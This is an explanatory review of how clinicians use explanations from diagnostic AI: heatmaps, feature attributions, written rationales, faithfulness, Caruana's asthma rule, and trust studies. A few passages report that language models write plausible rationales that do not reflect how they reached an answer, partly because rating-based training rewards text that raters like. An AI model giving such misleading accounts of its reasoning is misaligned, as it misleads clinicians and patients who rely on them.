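# How clinicians use explanations from diagnostic AI, and whether explanations let them audit a diagnosis

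## Diagnostic models and the explanations they give

A diagnostic model is a program that takes data about a patient, such as an X-ray, laboratory results or a written history, and returns a diagnosis or a probability for each of several diagnoses. Most current ones are neural networks, which are programs with up to billions of numbers (weights) that a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody can read the weights as medical rules, so developers often attach a model explanation, which is anything the program shows users as the reason for its output. A post hoc explanation is calculated after the fact, for a model whose workings nobody can read directly. There are many ways to calculate one. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations for medical images, and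 these studies covered 33 different methods.

An imaginary patient, a woman of 74, has been in hospital for two days and now needs high-flow oxygen. Her X-ray shows haze in both lungs, a large heart and a pacemaker. Her blood has a high level of BNP, a hormone that a strained heart releases, and a nearly normal level of procalcitonin, which tends to rise in bacterial infection. She may have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), the long-term narrowing of the airways common in smokers. The usual drugs are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD.

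*Combining chest X-rays and electronic health record (EHR) data using machine learning* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2021) describes a model for patients like her, built with data from 1,618 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. Suppose the model estimates a 72% probability that she has heart failure, 30% for pneumonia and 10% for COPD. These add up to more than 100% because the model estimates each disease separately and a patient can have more than one, as about one in ten of the Michigan patients did.

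### How the model learns from labelled cases

Training requires each patient's data to be paired with a label giving the right answer. In the Michigan model, an image network turns the X-ray into a list of numbers. The team first trained this network on large public collections of chest X-rays to predict the findings in radiologists' reports. The team also converted vital signs, laboratory values and demographic data into a list of 326 yes-or-no features, such as whether the temperature is between 37 and 38 degrees. The last stage of the model combines the two lists and computes the three probabilities. At the start of training, these are close to guesses. The training procedure compares them with the labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Jabbour and colleagues used 60% of the patients for training and 20% for choosing among versions of the model, and held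 back 20% for the final test.

The labels in that final test are the reference standard, the best available determination of the true diagnosis, against which the model is scored. No single test establishes the cause of acute respiratory failure, so seventeen physicians read the charts of whole hospital stays, including how each patient responded to treatment, and rated each of the three diseases from 1 (very likely the cause) to 4 (unlikely). A patient received the label for a disease if its average rating was below 2.5. Only 29% of patients had three or more reviewers, and 23% had just one.

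The reviewers often disagreed. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on pneumonia 78% of the time, but some of that agreement was due to chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.47 for pneumonia, 0.48 for heart failure and 0.56 for COPD.

The same model scores differently against different reference standards. Jabbour and colleagues report the AUROC, which is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it (0.5 is no better than guessing). The model reached 0.79 for pneumonia and 0.88 for COPD against the chart reviews, but only 0.71 and 0.76 against labels taken from billing codes and drug records at the same hospital. Some of that drop must come from the codes, since fewer than half of the patients with a COPD discharge code had COPD as the cause according to the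 chart review.

### A label with a threshold in it: plasma cells and myeloma

The diagnosis of multiple myeloma, a cancer of the antibody-making plasma cells in the bone marrow, depends partly on a count. The *Malaysian Expert Consensus Guidelines for the Diagnosis and Management of Multiple Myeloma*, published in 2026, require either that at least 10% of the marrow cells be plasma cells from a single clone or that a biopsy confirm a plasma cell tumour. The patient must also have a myeloma-defining event such as kidney damage, anaemia or bone lesions. In patients without such an event, the same 10% threshold helps separate smouldering myeloma, which doctors watch closely, from MGUS, a milder precursor.

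Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, uses this count to argue that a label is partly a professional convention. Plasma cells range from normal to very abnormal in appearance, and two experienced haematologists can classify a borderline cell differently without either making a mistake. When a majority vote decides the label, a cell that two of three experts called a plasma cell gets the same label in the training data as one on which all three agreed. Gitau proposes soft labels, which would record the first cell as two-thirds plasma cell. The paper reports no marrow data of its own, but measurements elsewhere support this concern. Gantana, Musekwa and Chapanduka (2024), in *Advances in estimating plasma cells in bone marrow*, conclude that there is no accepted reference method for the count. They also cite their own earlier experiment, in which readers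 estimated the percentage by eye from stained sections. Where plasma cells were sparse, the intraclass correlation between readers was 0.105, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

Chance adds to this because a standard count covers only 200 to 500 cells. If the true share is exactly 10%, the binomial distribution implies that 95% of 200-cell counts will give a share between about 6% and 14%, even if the reader classifies every cell correctly.

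The diagnosis also depends on which marrow sample is examined. Uehara, Sakuma and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of the plasma cell quantification method*, compared three kinds of sample from each of 197 patients who did not meet the criteria for full myeloma. With the same 10% plasma cell cut-off, 90.4% of them counted as MGUS on a smear of liquid marrow, 35.0% on a core biopsy and 27.4% on clotted marrow. Demyanets, Kaider and colleagues (2020), in *Biological properties of bone marrow plasma cells influence their recovery*, found the same gap in Vienna, where 108 of 145 patients below 10% on the smear were at or above it on the biopsy. These differences come from the samples rather than from experts' readings, and guidelines deal with them by taking the higher value. A model trained only on smear labels would still learn to place many patients below the cut-off whose biopsies put them at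 or above it, and its test score would not reveal this error if the test labels also came from smears.

### Sensitivity and calibration

Two measures of a model's performance, sensitivity and specificity, matter throughout the debate about explanations. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. For pneumonia, the Michigan model had a sensitivity of 81%, so it missed 19 of every 100 patients who had it. Sensitivity means little without specificity, which is the share of patients without the disease whom the model doesn't flag. The Michigan model's specificity for pneumonia was 60%. Both measures depend on the cut-off for flagging a patient, which Jabbour and colleagues set so that half of the flagged patients had the disease.

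A program can have high overall accuracy but very poor sensitivity. Gitau points out that plasma cells may make up only 1% to 15% of the cells on a smear. If they make up 5%, a program that labels every cell "not a plasma cell" is 95% accurate, with a sensitivity of zero.

Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Among patients given a 70% probability of a disease by a well-calibrated model, about 70% have it. Jabbour and colleagues measured calibration by sorting patients into fifths by predicted risk and comparing the average prediction in each fifth with the share who had the disease. They call the result fair. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. A program that gave every patient in the Michigan group a 22% probability of heart failure would be perfectly calibrated there, but it would not help a doctor tell which patients had it.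 Poor calibration can mislead doctors. If only half of the patients given a 72% probability have heart failure, a doctor will rely too much on that figure, and an explanation of how the model produced it will not correct the error.

### Five explanations for one patient

A **heatmap** shows the doctor the woman's X-ray with a coloured overlay, brightest over the heart, marking the regions said to have influenced the 72% most. The most common method is Grad-CAM, with 20 of the 101 method uses that Ud Din and colleagues counted. The network's last image layer holds a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly the heart failure score would change if the grid's values changed. It then adds up the weighted grids, drops the negative values and stretches the result over the X-ray. In symbols, heat = max(0, Σ wₖAₖ), where Aₖ is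 a grid and wₖ its weight. The overlay is coarse because the grids have far fewer cells than the image has pixels. In the Michigan work, the colours were also rescaled for each image, so the brightest spot is equally bright whether the evidence behind it was strong or weak.

**Feature attribution** gives the doctor a list of findings, each with a number showing how much it raised or lowered the prediction. In an invented example, the prediction starts at 22%, the average for all patients. The X-ray adds 21 points, BNP 18, creatinine (a measure of kidney function) 8 and age 6, and everything else together subtracts 3, for a total of 72%. SHAP, the best-known method, uses an idea from game theory. It adds the findings one at a time, filling in the missing ones with values from other patients, and records how much each addition changes the prediction. It then averages these changes over the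 possible orders of adding the findings. In practice, software approximates that average because there are far too many orders to compute. LIME, an alternative, makes many slightly altered copies of the patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results.

Jabbour and colleagues ranked features differently, by shuffling one finding at a time among the test patients and measuring how far the AUROC fell. This ranks features for the model as a whole, not for an individual patient. Procalcitonin ranked high for pneumonia, as a doctor would expect. But the model's input also records whether a test is missing, and patients who had a procalcitonin result at all were more likely to have pneumonia, presumably because someone already suspected it. A bar labelled "procalcitonin" therefore does not show whether the test's result mattered or the fact that it was ordered.

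**Similar past cases.** The doctor sees three earlier patients with their X-rays and final diagnoses, two with heart failure and one with pneumonia. The simplest way to find them is to compare the lists of numbers that the network computes for each image and pick the closest matches. Influence functions instead estimate how much the prediction would change if a given patient had been left out of the training data. Ud Din and colleagues also group counterfactuals with these methods. To make one, a second program alters the woman's own X-ray as little as possible until the model's diagnosis changes, and the doctor compares the two images.

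**Written rationale.** The Michigan model cannot produce text, but a large language model given the same case might write that the enlarged heart, the haze on both sides and the high BNP suggest heart failure, while the low procalcitonin makes pneumonia less likely. It produces this text the same way it produces the diagnosis, one word or word fragment at a time, each chosen based on what came before. The review *Critique of impure reason* describes how developers get models to write out reasoning steps, either by prompting for them (chain-of-thought prompting) or by training on worked examples and then on human ratings of the model's answers. It notes that the intermediate steps can be wrong. Training on ratings also rewards text that raters like, which may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

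The last option is to use a model simple enough to read, which needs no separate explanation. Logistic regression, which the Michigan team tried on the record data, gives each finding a fixed weight and adds up the weights. Such a model might start at −1.3 and add 1.4 for a high BNP, 0.5 for age over 70 and 0.4 for high creatinine. The total for this patient is 1.0, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns into 73%. Anyone can check that sum, but with 326 features a doctor can check the arithmetic and still not understand the model as a whole. A weighted sum of raw pixels would be no help with an X-ray. Concept bottleneck models are a compromise. A network first estimates named findings, such as "enlarged heart" or "fluid around the lungs", and a second stage computes the diagnosis from those findings alone.

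### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail in two separate ways. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what produced the output. If the overlay is brightest over the heart, but blanking out the heart leaves the probability at 72%, there is good reason to doubt that the overlay is faithful. Researchers have built sets of tests on this idea. Plausibility is how reasonable the explanation seems to its reader. A cardiologist who sees the bright patch on an enlarged heart will probably find it plausible, regardless of what the network computed.

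Plausibility is much the easier of the two to judge at the bedside, but the Michigan heatmaps are a reason to be cautious about it. When the model correctly diagnosed heart failure or pneumonia, the bright areas lay over the heart and lungs, but they also lay over appropriate anatomy when it was wrong. For COPD, the model's correct answers often came with a bright patch over the windpipe. This looks odd but may reflect a real sign of disease, because a narrowed windpipe can be a marker of severe airflow obstruction. Clinicians therefore can't tell whether a diagnosis is right just from how sensible its map looks.

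### Who wants an explanation

The woman's doctor has to choose a treatment now, and wants to know whether the 72% is based on anything the doctor has not already considered or has reason to discount. The patient may want a plain explanation of why she is getting the treatment, and some assurance that nobody overlooked an infection. A developer wants to find faults that can be repaired, and will accept an explanation too technical for use on a ward. The hospital that buys the model needs to know whether the model will work on the hospital's own patients, and what went wrong when it fails. Regulators want evidence they can inspect, and a record that lets someone trace an error afterwards.

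Ud Din and colleagues observe that AI specialists tend to put transparency and traceability first, while clinicians want help with the decision in front of them. The pacemaker on this patient's X-ray illustrates the difference. Jabbour and colleagues noticed that their model focused on pacemakers when it estimated heart failure, and they treat this as a possible shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease. A doctor who sees the overlay highlight the pacemaker may trust the 72% estimate less and order an ultrasound of the heart. A developer who sees the same overlay has a reason to test the model on heart failure patients without pacemakers, which requires more than one X-ray.

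## Checking a diagnosis, reviewing the model's reasoning and auditing the model

The doctor's ultrasound checks the diagnosis, while the developer's test on patients without pacemakers checks the model. Judging from the overlay whether a pacemaker is a good reason to diagnose heart failure is a third task, which reviews the model's reasoning. People call all three "auditing the AI", which makes it easy to mistake success at one for success at another.

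A **clinical check** tests whether this patient has this disease. The evidence comes from tests on the patient, such as an ultrasound, a sputum culture or a biopsy, or from the patient's response to a dose of diuretic. The treating doctor can do the check without knowing how the model works, sometimes within the hour and sometimes only after weeks. The result would be the same whether a program or a colleague had suggested heart failure.

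A **reasoning review** checks whether the model reached one output in an acceptable way. A clinician compares the model's explanation with the patient's record and with medical knowledge. This can take a few seconds before the clinician acts on the advice, or a committee can do it afterwards. In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two ophthalmologists checked language models' answers to diagnostic questions for five kinds of error: ignoring an important feature that was present in the history, ignoring the absence of one, making either mistake with the signs on examination, and considering too few alternative diagnoses. *MedGuideX* (2026) describes a review without the clinical check. Physicians compared two models' rationales on 30 cases in which both models had named the correct disease, so only the quality of the reasoning could decide the comparison.

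A **model audit** measures where the model goes wrong across many patients. It requires many cases with trustworthy labels, or many test inputs, which the auditor can sort by age, hospital, scanner or the presence of a pacemaker. Developers, hospitals and regulators can do this before the model goes into use and at intervals afterwards. A doctor with one patient can't, because one result doesn't show a pattern. An audit also doesn't establish whether a particular diagnosis is correct, since a model with 95% accuracy in every subgroup is still wrong about one patient in 20, and the doctor can't learn from the audit which patient that is.

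### When the diagnosis and the reasoning come apart

A clinical check and a reasoning review can have opposite results for the same output. The table below shows an example of each combination. The tuberculosis case comes from *Learning to Make Rare and Complex Diagnoses With Generative AI Assistance*, where several language models chose the correct disease and cited the right findings. The mild viral illness example is an error that *CURE-Med* (2026) reports for a small language model. The other two examples are invented and concern the woman with the pacemaker.

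| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagnosis right** | Miliary tuberculosis, because tiny nodules lie scattered through both lungs of a patient with a history of respiratory illness. | Heart failure, because the X-ray shows a pacemaker. The ultrasound confirms that the woman's heart is failing. |
| **Diagnosis wrong** | Heart failure, because the heart is large, BNP is high and procalcitonin is nearly normal. The woman has viral pneumonia, which often leaves procalcitonin low, and her heart has been large for years. | Early lung infection, in a patient with a mild viral illness who has no fever and no trouble breathing. |

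A wrong diagnosis reached by sound reasoning may be the fault of the data rather than the model. A good doctor with the same X-ray and blood results might also have diagnosed heart failure. Unsound reasoning that leads to the right diagnosis does not harm this patient, but it could harm the next one, such as a man with pneumonia and a pacemaker. It is therefore worth reporting to whoever audits the model, even after the ultrasound has settled the woman's diagnosis.

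### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which patients already diagnosed with pneumonia would die. The plan was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

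Doctors regard asthma as a serious risk factor in pneumonia, so the project's members asked them about the rule that patients with asthma were less likely to die. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the doctors decided that the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help sooner, and hospitals usually admitted them, often directly to intensive care. This worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to decide on admission could have sent them home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

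A standard accuracy test would not have revealed the danger. The test patients came from the same data as the training patients and had received the same kind of care, so the asthma rule would have made predictions for them more accurate. Reading the model brought the rule to people's attention, but intensive care does not appear in the rule, so the doctors had to supply that explanation. Whether the rule is a fault also depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would want to keep it, because asthma patients who received the usual care did die less often.

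The project chose logistic regression over the neural networks because the networks might have learned faults that nobody knew about. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside them, but it seemed safe to assume that a more accurate model trained on the same patients had learned it too. That fault could be repaired, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but there might be others. In Caruana and colleagues' example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also receive aggressive treatment and so look like low-risk patients. The logistic regression model had learned the asthma pattern as well, but a person could correct it by changing the weight.

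Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of the project's patients, about 11% of whom had died. They trained a more accurate readable model on 9,847 of these patients and tested it on the other 4,352. The model has the form

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant. Instead of a fixed weight, each finding xⱼ has a curve fⱼ that can rise and fall across its values, and ten pairs of findings have a joint term fᵢⱼ. A person can look at each of the 56 terms on a graph. The AUROC was 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression.

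The asthma effect appeared again, and an expert could remove it by setting its term to zero. The graphs also showed two suspicious effects that the original project had missed, since chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause as for asthma, but they want further investigation before anyone edits those terms. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because whoever prepared the records had coded all normal rates as zero, which left no rates between 40 and 120 in the data.

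This was a model audit, because people found the rule by reading the whole model, not because a doctor noticed something odd in one patient's prediction. An auditor may not need a readable model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, reversed the effect of known risk factors in models of stroke outcome, and a language model with access only to the predictions detected the reversal in 21 of 24 runs.

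### The argument that explanations let clinicians audit a diagnosis

An explanation shown to a doctor at the bedside is supposed to help diagnose that particular patient. Savage, Nayak and colleagues (2024) say in *Diagnostic reasoning prompts reveal the potential for large language model interpretability* that a clinician can judge whether an answer is true by judging whether the facts and logic in its written rationale are correct. For explanations in general, the argument needs three premises.

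1. The explanation is faithful, so it reports what produced the output.
2. The clinician can tell sound reasoning from unsound.
3. Unsound reasoning reliably marks a wrong diagnosis, and sound reasoning a right one.

Explanations that stay the same when the evidence changes would count against premise 1. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, report that after 72.9% of clinically meaningful edits to exam questions, the language models' written reasoning didn't reflect the edit and the answer didn't change. Premise 2 would be weakened if clinicians approved explanations of wrong outputs about as often as those of right ones, or followed wrong advice just as often with an explanation as without. Clinicians may struggle to tell right explanations from wrong ones. *From Small to Large* (2026) shows a right and a wrong answer to the same exam question that are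 equally fluent and confident and differ on a single anatomical fact.

Premise 3 can fail even if every explanation is faithful and every clinician is a perfect judge of reasoning. The best direct evidence for the premise comes from Savage and colleagues. Two physicians read 100 rationales that GPT-4, a model from 2023, had written for exam-style cases. They found false logic in 65% of the rationales for wrong answers and 18% of those for right answers. If the model was right in 78 of the 100 cases, which was its rate on the whole test, then its answers were right about 89% of the time when the physicians found no false logic and about 50% of the time when they did. But they found no false logic in the rationales for the other 35% of wrong answers. They also hadn't seen the cases, like a doctor who reads the model's summary without examining the patient, so they could hardly have noticed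 a finding that the rationale left out.

*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a larger comparison, scored ten models separately on diagnosis and reasoning over 3,033 case-model pairs. The two scores were always less than 3 points apart, which seems to support premise 3 more strongly, but the scoring rule alone would tie them together. Reasoning scored well only if it closely matched an expert panel's, and a rationale for the wrong disease can hardly match an argument for the right one. It is therefore hard to agree with the paper that the result rules out superficial pattern-matching. A doctor at the bedside also has no panel's answer to compare the rationale with.

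Other results count against the premise because they show that right answers often come with bad reasoning. *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, by Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), evaluates a version of GPT-4 that could read images. The model chose the correct answer in 81.6% of the cases in a medical journal's picture quiz, but 35.5% of those correct choices had a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misread the image. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey, cites a study of rheumatoid arthritis in which a model reached 95% diagnostic accuracy while about 68% of its reasoning traces contained clinically incorrect steps. In the best case for premise 3, all five wrong diagnoses in every 100 would have flawed traces. A doctor who rejected every diagnosis with a flawed trace would then reject about 68, of which five would be wrong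 and about 63 would be right.

Models also give good reasoning for wrong answers. In *Development of a Human Evaluation Framework and Correlation with Automated Metrics*, ChatGPT's median score was 0.933 for reasoning accuracy but only 0.667 for diagnostic accuracy. These are different scales, so the gap is only suggestive. In the study with the tuberculosis case, all but one of the models gave a logical explanation for whatever diagnosis they chose.

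Premise 3 seems true as a tendency, but not reliable enough for a doctor to use as a rule. Most of these numbers come from older models, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. That may not support the premise, because as a model makes fewer crude errors, a larger share of its remaining errors could be like the one in the woman's viral pneumonia case, where the reasoning was sound but the data were misleading.

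### What a sound-looking explanation is worth

In an invented example of this tendency, a model flags 100 patients as having a disease, and 80 of them have it. A doctor reads the model's explanations and judges 72 of the 80 correct diagnoses to be sound, but also 12 of the 20 incorrect ones. A second doctor ignores the explanations and orders a separate test for each patient, which confirms 72 of the correct diagnoses and 4 of the incorrect ones.

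| | Right calls | Wrong calls | Chance that the call is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flagged patients | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Explanation looks sound | 72 | 12 | 72/84 = 86% |
| Explanation looks unsound | 8 | 8 | 8/16 = 50% |
| Test confirms the call | 72 | 4 | 72/76 = 95% |
| Test does not confirm it | 8 | 16 | 8/24 = 33% |

When the explanation looks sound, the chance that the diagnosis is right rises only from 80% to 86%. A doctor who relies on that impression misses 12 of the 20 errors, compared with 4 for a doctor who relies on the test.

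Both methods approve the same number of right calls, so they differ only in how many wrong ones they approve. The doctor starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a call is right. The explanation looks sound for 90% of right calls and 60% of wrong ones, a ratio of 1.5, so a sound-looking explanation multiplies the odds by 1.5, to 6 to 1. The test confirms 90% of right calls and 20% of wrong ones, a ratio of 4.5, so confirmation raises the odds to 18 to 1. If a developer made the explanations so convincing that all 100 looked sound, the ratio would be 1, and the chance that an approved call is right would be 80%, the same as before the doctor read the explanation.

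One reason to expect a separate test to do better than an explanation is that the explanation comes from the same data as the diagnosis. If those data led to a wrong diagnosis, they can mislead the reader too, whereas an ultrasound adds information the model did not have. But tests cost money and take time, and some carry risks, while reading an explanation takes seconds. The doctor could therefore use explanations to decide whom to test. If the test works equally well in that group, testing only the 16 patients with unsound-looking explanations would catch six or seven errors, compared with two or three for 16 patients chosen at random.

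Selective prediction is an alternative to explanations for this purpose. Gitau argues for this approach, in which a model gives no answer when its confidence is low and the case goes to an expert. It works only if the model is well calibrated.

### Explanations that let the user verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets the user verify the answer. In its main example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze. A person who gets only that report must either trust it or solve the maze. If the program also draws the path, the person can see in seconds whether it crosses a wall, regardless of how the program found it. This check can confirm that there is a way through but can't rule one out, because the maze may have another path even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

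Fok and Weld collected 29 published comparisons and asked whether people working with a model and its explanations did better than either the people or the model alone. They judged that the explanation allowed verification in five of the 29, and the team did better in all five. The team did better in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people also did better when they saw only the recommendation and a confidence score. These judgments fit the results perfectly, which is a reason for some caution, because Fok and Weld made the judgments themselves and presumably knew the results. The five successes involved a maze, trivia and multiple-choice questions. The only comparison about treating patients, which concerned sepsis, was one of the 21 in which the team did not do better.

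Some diagnoses resemble the maze. If a model marks a thin line on a wrist X-ray as a fracture, a radiologist can look at the spot and see whether the bone is broken. As with the maze, a mark on healthy bone doesn't rule out a fracture somewhere else. The woman's diagnosis is much harder to check. The Michigan physicians often disagreed about such patients, even with the charts of whole hospital stays. Much of that evidence doesn't exist yet when her doctor has to choose a drug, so no explanation of the 72% can contain it.

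When the right answer becomes known only later, or depends partly on chance, Fok and Weld recommend judging a doctor's reliance on a model by what the doctor could know at the time. It is reasonable for the doctor to follow their own judgment or the model's, whichever is more likely to be right, even if it turns out to be wrong for a particular patient.

On this view, most medical explanations can only expose gross flaws, as when a lung cancer model's heatmap highlights an artifact outside the lung. Few wrong answers have such flaws, since a model can be wrong for a believable reason. A doctor who finds a flaw still has to make the diagnosis from scratch, and may discard a right answer.

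In Fok and Weld's variation on the maze, there are three exits and the person has to decide which is nearest. They conjecture that drawing the shortest path to the recommended exit would not help much, because the person can't compare it with anything, but that drawing the shortest paths to all three would help. A list of reasons for heart failure is like the single path, so her doctor also needs the evidence for and against pneumonia and COPD.

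If explanations help by letting clinicians verify a diagnosis, faithfulness matters less for a single decision than premise 1 implies. Suppose the fracture model marked a line on the X-ray but based its diagnosis on something else in the image. A radiologist who looks at the line and sees a broken bone has still made a correct diagnosis. But the unfaithful mark is a serious problem for the developer, because it hides the feature the model will use on later X-rays.

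## How clinicians read and use explanations

Clinicians use explanations to verify a model's answer, as when a radiologist looks at a marked line on a wrist X-ray. They also use them to reassure themselves, settle a disagreement with the model or defend a decision, and sometimes they ignore the explanations.

Clinicians' need for reasons is clearest when a tool gives none. *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) reports a study of radiologists at a major US hospital who used AI tools to assess breast cancer, lung cancer and bone age. The tools' results often differed from a radiologist's first judgement and came with no reason, which left the radiologist less certain. In only one of the three departments did radiologists regularly incorporate the AI's result into their final judgement, by working out how it related to what they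 already knew. Radiologists in the other two departments made their final judgements without it.

An explanation gives the doctor specific points to dispute. Suppose the doctor of the woman with the pacemaker suspects pneumonia, but the model favours heart failure. If a list of findings shows that BNP raised the model's estimate of heart failure the most, the doctor can ask whether something else might explain the BNP. Without the list, the doctor can only compare the model's conclusion with their own.

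Clinicians also read explanations to see whether the model's reasoning resembles their own. Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic while they tried out a model on invented patient records. The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers to estimate the probability that each of four treatments is suitable, one each for depression, panic disorder, social phobia and specific phobia. Three features helped the psychologists trust it. Violin plots showed the uncertainty in each estimate, with wider shapes for greater uncertainty. A list of findings for and against each prediction resembled the way the psychologists reasoned, and the model grouped answers into scores like those they knew from their work.

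Kelly and colleagues describe the psychologists as first making sense of the output, then considering what could go wrong, and finally deciding under what conditions they would rely on it. The psychologists would accept it for screening patients before an interview, as long as it flagged any risk of suicide, and they wanted continuing data on its performance.

Radiologists reacted similarly in *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, which concerns a model for judging how far a cancer has spread. Explanations that marked features in the scan made them more confident in the AI when the marks matched what they had seen themselves, and less confident when the marks exposed an error. They also found the marks useful for locating lesions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes many diagnostic studies in which the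 AI reduced the work of searching, for example by highlighting regions, while clinicians kept the final decision. Highlights used this way are both part of the AI's answer and a reason for it.

A doctor might also show an explanation to a colleague or to the patient's family to justify a treatment. This use depends on how plausible the explanation is, whether or not it is faithful. Researchers can easily overlook this use. Ud Din and colleagues sorted the outcomes of their 51 imaging studies into six kinds, including understanding, trust, decisions and preference, but none covers justifying a decision to someone else.

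Explanations don't always change clinicians' diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues' review describes a trial in an emergency department where 45 physicians received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. They may have ignored the heatmaps, or looked at them and been unmoved. Eye-tracking, which records where a person looks, gives more direct evidence about attention. In one eye-tracking experiment in the review, physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. An explanation can hardly work as a warning if physicians don't study it more closely when the advice is unsafe.

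### Reported trust and actual reliance

Trust is usually what a clinician reports in a questionnaire, while reliance is how far the clinician's decision follows the advice. Of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed, 57 measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those used self-reports. The questions vary widely. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust in AI* describes a survey that asked 295 physicians in Taiwan whether they would trust and use a more explainable system, and a study that used the confidence of 13 radiologists assessing knee images as a proxy for trust. Four of the seven imaging studies in that review linked explanations to higher trust. These findings do not establish how the same clinicians would act on a particular piece of advice.

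A 2022 experiment measured the opinions and behaviour of 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest specialists in internal or emergency medicine. Each read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI, correct for six and wrong for two. Each physician saw only one of two types of explanation. Local explanations were boxes drawn around the region behind the advice. Physicians given global explanations saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease and were told that the AI had found it similar to the patient's X-ray.

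The researchers found no evidence that the type of explanation affected how useful physicians rated the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. But physicians shown boxes aligned their diagnoses with the advice more readily and after less thought, whether the advice was right or wrong. The researchers call this "simple trust", or reliance without verification. A hospital that surveyed these physicians could have concluded that the two explanations were interchangeable. Dr Yi, one of the researchers, warned against relying too much on the computer and advised developers to consider how each form of explanation might affect reliance, according to RSNA, the radiology society whose journal published the experiment.

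### Boxes, typical cases and clinical concepts

The boxes did lead to better diagnoses when the advice was right. Physicians were correct 92.8% of the time with boxes and 85.3% with typical cases. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with boxes and 26.1% with typical cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment may have had too few cases with wrong advice to detect a real difference.

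Who benefited from the boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence. When the advice was correct, physicians who weren't radiologists did better with boxes only if the stated confidence was high, while radiologists did better with them only if it was low. The researchers don't establish why. Boxes may save radiologists some searching in doubtful cases, while other physicians may need high stated confidence before they will act on what a box shows.

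Every physician in the experiment received an explanation, so the results can't show whether either type is better than the advice alone. Radiologists also made the explanations by hand to imitate a good AI, so the results may not apply to software that draws its own boxes or heatmaps, which may put them in the wrong place.

Later work supports part of the case for local explanations. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a review, finds that health professionals are more interested in why a model reached one patient's result than in how it works generally. In the cancer staging study, radiologists could catch local errors by checking marked lesions one by one, but the marks didn't show well enough how the model had classified the cancer as a whole. They most trusted an explanation that followed clinical reasoning, though it took more mental effort to read, while an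 abstract visualisation often undermined their trust. A box may therefore be more useful for a question about one spot on an image than for a judgement that combines many findings.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude in their imaging review that heatmaps and similar methods tend to improve clinicians' opinions of a system more than their diagnoses, and that examples and clinical concepts look more promising. Their strongest evidence for examples is an experiment in which 118 people rated counterfactual images above two kinds of heatmap for understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a radiologist would use a counterfactual image.

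The closest comparison between heatmaps and concept-based explanations comes from two studies of prostate MRI. In one, ten radiologists rated heatmap-type explanations low for trust, clarity and usefulness, mainly because the highlighted areas were in the wrong places. In the other, seven clinicians used interactive explanations based on clinical concepts, with positive results for understanding, trust and the accuracy of their cancer scores. The contrast is only suggestive, because the groups were small and the study designs differed. It is also unclear whether the radiologists disliked heatmaps in general or only inaccurate ones.

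### What the favourable results compare

At face value, the totals in this review are encouraging. Of 33 studies that measured trust or confidence directly, 24 found that explanations raised it, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, usually by diagnostic accuracy, 23 found an improvement, six had mixed results, four found no change and one found a decline.

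However, the totals for decisions combine different comparisons. Some studies compared AI advice that came with an explanation to the same advice without one, which isolates the effect of the explanation. Others compared clinicians who had an AI and its explanation with clinicians who had neither. In those studies, accurate predictions could produce the whole improvement even if nobody read the explanations.

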